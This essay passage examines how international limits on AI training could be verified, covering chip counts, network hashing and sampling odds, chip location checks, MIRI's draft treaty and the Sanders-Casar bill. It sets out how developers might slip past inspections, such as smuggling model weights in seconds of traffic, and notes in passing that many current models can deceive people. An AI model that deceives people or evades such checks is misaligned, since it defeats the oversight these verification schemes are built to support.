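The fifth condition is in tension with the others. The easier an attack is to prepare, the less there is to see and the less time there is to stop it. If someone could make a bomb from glass and a battery in five minutes, an officer watching the feed might see it and still be too late. Universal monitoring is therefore the answer only for a technology that is so easy to use that every other control fails, but slow and conspicuous enough to be caught on camera in time.

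No known weapon meets all five conditions. Nuclear weapons fail the second, because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and inspectors can count them. Engineered pathogens come closer, since one release could spread worldwide and the knowledge is hard to contain. But an attacker may still need DNA from a supplier that screens its orders, and vaccines, masks and clean air could limit the damage. Laboratory machines that make DNA could make that screening less effective. They would also make the fifth condition harder to meet, because a camera around the neck of someone making a pathogen would mostly show them moving small amounts of clear liquid between tubes, as thousands of vaccine researchers do every day.

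## Limits on AI: from data centres to researchers and home computers

Developers train leading AI systems in buildings that inspectors can find. Laboratory work is harder to monitor, since even a camera around a scientist's neck would show little of what is in a test tube. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple calculation such as an addition. The leading systems need so many of these operations that their developers fill whole buildings with specialised chips.

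### Why anyone can check a large training run

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If it averages half that speed, one H100 would need about 64 years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need 23 days. Finishing such a run within weeks therefore requires a great many chips connected by very fast links.

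Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. Each H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not including cooling. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can start with those companies' sales records.

AI chips resemble enriched uranium in being scarce and countable, but they have far more lawful uses. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider computing power much more "dual-use" than nuclear material or even DNA synthesis tools. The chips that could train a forbidden model are also used to answer customers' questions. An inspector therefore has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, but a company's most valuable secrets also pass through them.

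### Checking machines and questioning staff

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared work follows the rules and that the country isn't also doing undeclared work. The IAEA learned the importance of the second check in Iraq. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves smaller users alone. They describe six "layers" of checks, any one of which could in principle verify compliance if states implemented it fully.

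| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip keeps a log of its own work | Rivals have to trust the chip's maker, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| **Network taps** | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
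| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Governments use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need little new technology, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on them. The technical checks would intrude less on employees but would take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie detectors, which would make interviews more useful, would be easy to abuse.

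### From a chip to a yes or no

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical checks could then roughly follow the steps below, the second of which Cankaya and colleagues have designed in detail.

1. **Locate the chips.** Each government declares its data centres, and inspectors compare the chips there with manufacturers' records. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites.
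2. **Record the traffic.** A device on every link between the data centre and the outside world computes a "hash" of each message. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The other government receives the hashes, and the company keeps the messages.
3. **Measure the work.** Sensors estimate how much computing the chips did, and inspectors compare the total with the jobs the company declared.
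4. **Choose samples.** The other government picks hashes at random. The company has to send the matching data to a separate, guarded facility.
5. **Recompute.** Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the job again and see whether the result is the same. They can then test whether the job obeyed the rules.
6. **Report.** The other government learns whether the samples passed, without seeing the data or the model.

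The hashes reveal later edits, because if a company rewrote a message, it would no longer match the hash the other government already held.

The sampling follows the formula that nuclear inspectors use. If a company misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random samples have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. But a company might need to hide much less than that. A model with 100 billion internal numbers, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A busy link carrying 100 gigabits a second can send the model in eight seconds, and the transfer would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the day's traffic. If someone smuggled out the model once, 3,200 samples of that day's traffic would have only about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 32,000. Inspectors of a plutonium store also have to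 check far more when a single item matters.

Measuring the work has a similar weakness. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the sensors could be wrong by 10 per cent, the uncertainty would be larger than an entire forbidden training run. With 100,000 chips, the error would have to stay below about 0.8 per cent to keep the uncertainty smaller than one such run. Inspectors would need the other checks to make up for this uncertainty. Plants that handle plutonium in bulk have the same problem with "material unaccounted for".

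### What the verifier learns and what nobody has built

The government doing the checking would receive hashes and couldn't reconstruct the messages from them. But it would presumably learn how busy the data centre was, since more traffic produces more hashes.

The company also needs to know that the recording device isn't leaking its secrets, while the other government needs to know that the company hasn't rigged it. Negotiators met the same difficulty with the sealed computers proposed for checking warheads. Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't rely on any processor that both sides have to trust. A passive optical splitter gives the company a copy of every signal that goes to the other government, so it can confirm that only correct hashes leave. The device also rewrites parts of each message where somebody could hide a code, and evens out the timing. Both sides help generate its random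 numbers through a coin-flipping procedure, so neither can choose them.

Customers' privacy gets less protection. The company has to keep everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues designed the system around traffic between AI models and their users, so the archive would include people's conversations with chatbots. The foreign government would not read them, but the company's own government might later demand them. Exempting those conversations would leave an obvious place to hide other data, so a treaty would need strict rules on who could open the archive and when the company had to delete it.

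Inspectors could also use the checking facility to verify much more than the size of a training run. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules require inspectors to first identify the models, data and code so they can test them. This makes the equipment useful for whatever agreement governments eventually reach, but also easier to repurpose than a seal on a drum of uranium. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and they want strict limits on what taps and sensors can collect.

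Much of this does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a recording device and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it harder to send out the results of secret work but would not directly stop the work. Guards would still have to prevent people from carrying a model out on a portable drive. Rerunning a job exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results when chips do the arithmetic in a different order. Baker and colleagues say engineers also still have to develop or build tamper-proof enclosures, suitable sensors and small computing centres that both sides trust. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect cheats to be able to get around the technical checks until there has been substantial progress.

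### Nvidia and the location of its chips

The first step, finding out where the chips are, has already caused a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get them there. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, lacks the resources to track the chips through many companies and countries.

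Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He wanted rules that would require tracking and prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House that May. The bill would require manufacturers to include a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it.

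One method of locating a chip uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the signal travel faster. TechSpot cites the former engineer Tim Fist, who says this would show which country a chip is in. The method would not show what the chip was computing.

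On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands for tracking, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that building in such controls would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

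Foster had argued that his proposal was practical because much of the technology was already present. To a Chinese buyer, this sounded like an admission. Engineers' ability to add tracking did not show that they had secretly done so, but the Chinese government had reason to worry about what future chips might contain.

The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated some of this concern. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, the draft excluded consumer hardware and avoided language suggesting a mandatory kill switch. It put off more invasive measures, such as automatic reports on a chip's activity, until after a feasibility study. A location check alone is much easier to defend than Foster's original combination of a location check and a shutdown function, which would have given officials a means of control as well as information, as China's health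 codes did.

American opponents have concentrated on whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters replied that engineers had already demonstrated location checks on H100s, as Dorsey (2026) noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* for the Heritage Foundation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complained of a "Catch-22" because the industry wanted the checks proven at global scale before anyone could deploy them at that scale. It also quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

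In November 2026 Foster said Nvidia's representatives had gone further in private. He described their reaction to the bill's measures as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The bill was then one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the annual defence bill.

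Location checks reveal only where a machine is, so they are close to verification. But China has not agreed to them, and an American company would run them under American law. Verifying a treaty between the two countries would require equipment that China also trusted, and the dispute over the H20 suggests that Beijing would be reluctant to trust security features inside an American chip. That is an argument for devices outside the chip that both sides can inspect.

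### A treaty with three lines

The most detailed draft treaty for halting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

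| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. People could keep using those models, although many were trained with more compute than the main limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model.

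The draft also requires anyone with linked chips that together are more powerful than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies but very few private individuals.

The cluster rule enforces the ban on the largest training runs much better than the approval requirement for smaller ones. At half speed, 16 H100s would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a forbidden run would be impractically slow for anyone outside the monitored sites. But the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days, so a small company could do training that legally required approval without any inspector seeing it.

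Any AI development that exceeded the limits without authorisation would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for. The 1946 plan for atomic energy similarly treated unauthorised uranium mines as a "red light". Such rules work best when the forbidden activity is rare and easy to recognise.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the coalition's governing council. Either could veto its technical body's decisions, while other coalition members would have to accept the rules with much less say over them. The council would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each government's own intelligence gathering, much as the Soviet-American treaties protected spy satellites. Countries outside the treaty could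 own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could take stronger measures to disrupt it.

### How a fixed limit reaches a home computer

The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that this number falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after t years.

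Progress may now be faster. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed this mostly to the use of AI in the research. The estimate measures what models can do, not how much computing their training needs. But if training efficiency also improved twice as fast, the computing needed would fall to a ninth of its previous level each year.

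The table shows how long it would be before different machines could match a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, assuming 90 days of training with chips running at half speed.

| Machine | Operations in 90 days | Wait if needs fall to a third each year | Wait if needs fall to a ninth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | None | None |
| 16 H100s | 6.2 × 10²² | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
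| One H100 | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 5.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Home computer a fifth as fast as an H100 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 years | 3.3 years |

The last row describes something like an expensive gaming computer. Its memory would be too small for many models, so the wait would probably be longer. A home computer that matched a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would not be a superintelligence, since companies have already released models that took more computing. The danger the treaty is meant to prevent lies at some unknown level above the limit.

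The calculation still shows why a fixed limit weakens over time. At the slower rate, a model that originally took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²² after about 4.2 years, and its developer would need no approval. To keep the limit on chip clusters as strict as it was at the start, the coalition would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to about one after two and a half years, when inspectors would be looking in offices and homes.

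Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead keep training from becoming more efficient.

### Watching the researchers

The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods and into anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence of illegal research.

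Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues aim to avoid invasive methods, but they list "tracking researchers" among the elements that a government could abuse. In 1946, Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants rejected an approach that would have required inspectors to track scientists in much the same way. Checking on AI researchers this way would be surveillance, because governments would routinely monitor particular people whether or not anyone suspected them.

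Monitoring researchers would affect far fewer people than monitoring every home computer. Even 50,000 researchers are only about one in 160,000 people worldwide, and they would know why the government was interested in them. But this approach depends on AI research remaining a job for a small number of specialists. If AI systems can do much of the work, the government would also have to monitor anyone who can run a capable model. The METR estimate suggests that AI already speeds up research at one leading company.

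Ideas are also harder to inspect than chips. A researcher can test a new method on a small machine that the treaty does not restrict, then describe it in a few pages. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of sudden advances, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone could discover something similar without breaking the limit on training.

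Limits on research raise a free-speech problem that limits on chips do not. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Governments can sometimes restrict protected speech, and Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already limits publication of nuclear research. But secrecy has been hard to maintain even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American government temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades, so a government would be trying to restrict additions to knowledge that people all over the world already have.

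### Whether acting early means watching less

Supporters of early limits argue that delay makes every later check more intrusive. Today inspectors could concentrate on big data centres. After several more years, there would be more chips in more places, governments might have built secret sites, and training would need less equipment. Scher and colleagues also want limits in place before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, they argue, limits on training are no longer enough, because somebody also has to control who runs it. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so the checks would have to be more invasive. They say the same of a model that can substantially automate AI research.

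The argument is persuasive about chips, because inspectors can count equipment more easily while there is less of it and large projects still need to concentrate it. It is less persuasive that monitoring will stay limited, because that depends on the research restrictions working. If they failed, the coalition would already have inspectors, a register of chips and the power to extend its rules. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of a cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research whenever delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This power would be useful in an emergency, but it would also let the coalition extend its limits to smaller machines without negotiating a new treaty.

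Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing the treaty with having no treaty. Without one, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which might give one to ten people unrivalled power. If they are right about how close and how powerful superintelligence is, monitoring tens of thousands of researchers is much less dangerous than allowing that to happen. To someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible, the treaty would offer very little benefit in return for a permanent inspectorate.

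### The Sanders-Casar bill

The American proposal closest to MIRI's is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower threshold than the ability to destroy humanity, although the definition also includes systems that could disempower humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

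The bill's most far-reaching part would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. A precursor, in the bill's wording as quoted by Reason, is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

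Reason mainly objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that today's models could automate research to build smarter AI. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. This is consistent with Reason's reading, because many simpler systems have none of the traits. Reason also objects that criminal penalties would cover recklessness as well as deliberate violations. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

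The word "possess" could extend the bill to ordinary computers. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open model and run it at home. If the model could deceive people, as many current models can, its owner would seem to have a forbidden system, however few chips they owned. Prosecutors might ignore such people, and the sponsors' summary mentions monitoring only "frontier AI systems". But a government that seriously tried to enforce the ban on possession would have to find out what people kept on their own computers, which would raise most of the objections that Apple's photo scanning did.

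A limit on FLOP is crude, but an outsider can tell from the size of a training run whether somebody has broken it. A rule against anything that "could lead to" superintelligence requires a judgement about how the technology will develop, which its own designers struggle to predict. Inspectors would have to test each model, and companies might not know whether they had broken the law until the tests were over. Compliance would be easier to verify if the bill tied its bans to named tests with published pass marks, and the bill's reach would be easier to limit if the ban on possession applied only to organisations with large computing centres.

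Some critics accept much of the reasoning behind the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, but thinks that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary and that the United States needs an AI agency. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the broader bill, which, Reason notes, never defines recursive self-improvement.

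### Calls for a deal that both sides can check

Other proposals in 2026 focused on verification. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described it as a race the United States was winning.

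An agreement between countries to slow down together would answer the objection that a pause by one country gives another the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each government would therefore want to be sure that the other had slowed down, but the equipment that could best confirm this has mostly not been built yet.

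Baker and colleagues recommend paying for research, pilot projects and attempts to defeat the checks before governments need them. The checks work best on large sites, and delay would let training move to smaller ones. If the equipment takes five years to build and the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 1,000 chips today will take about four by the time inspectors are ready.
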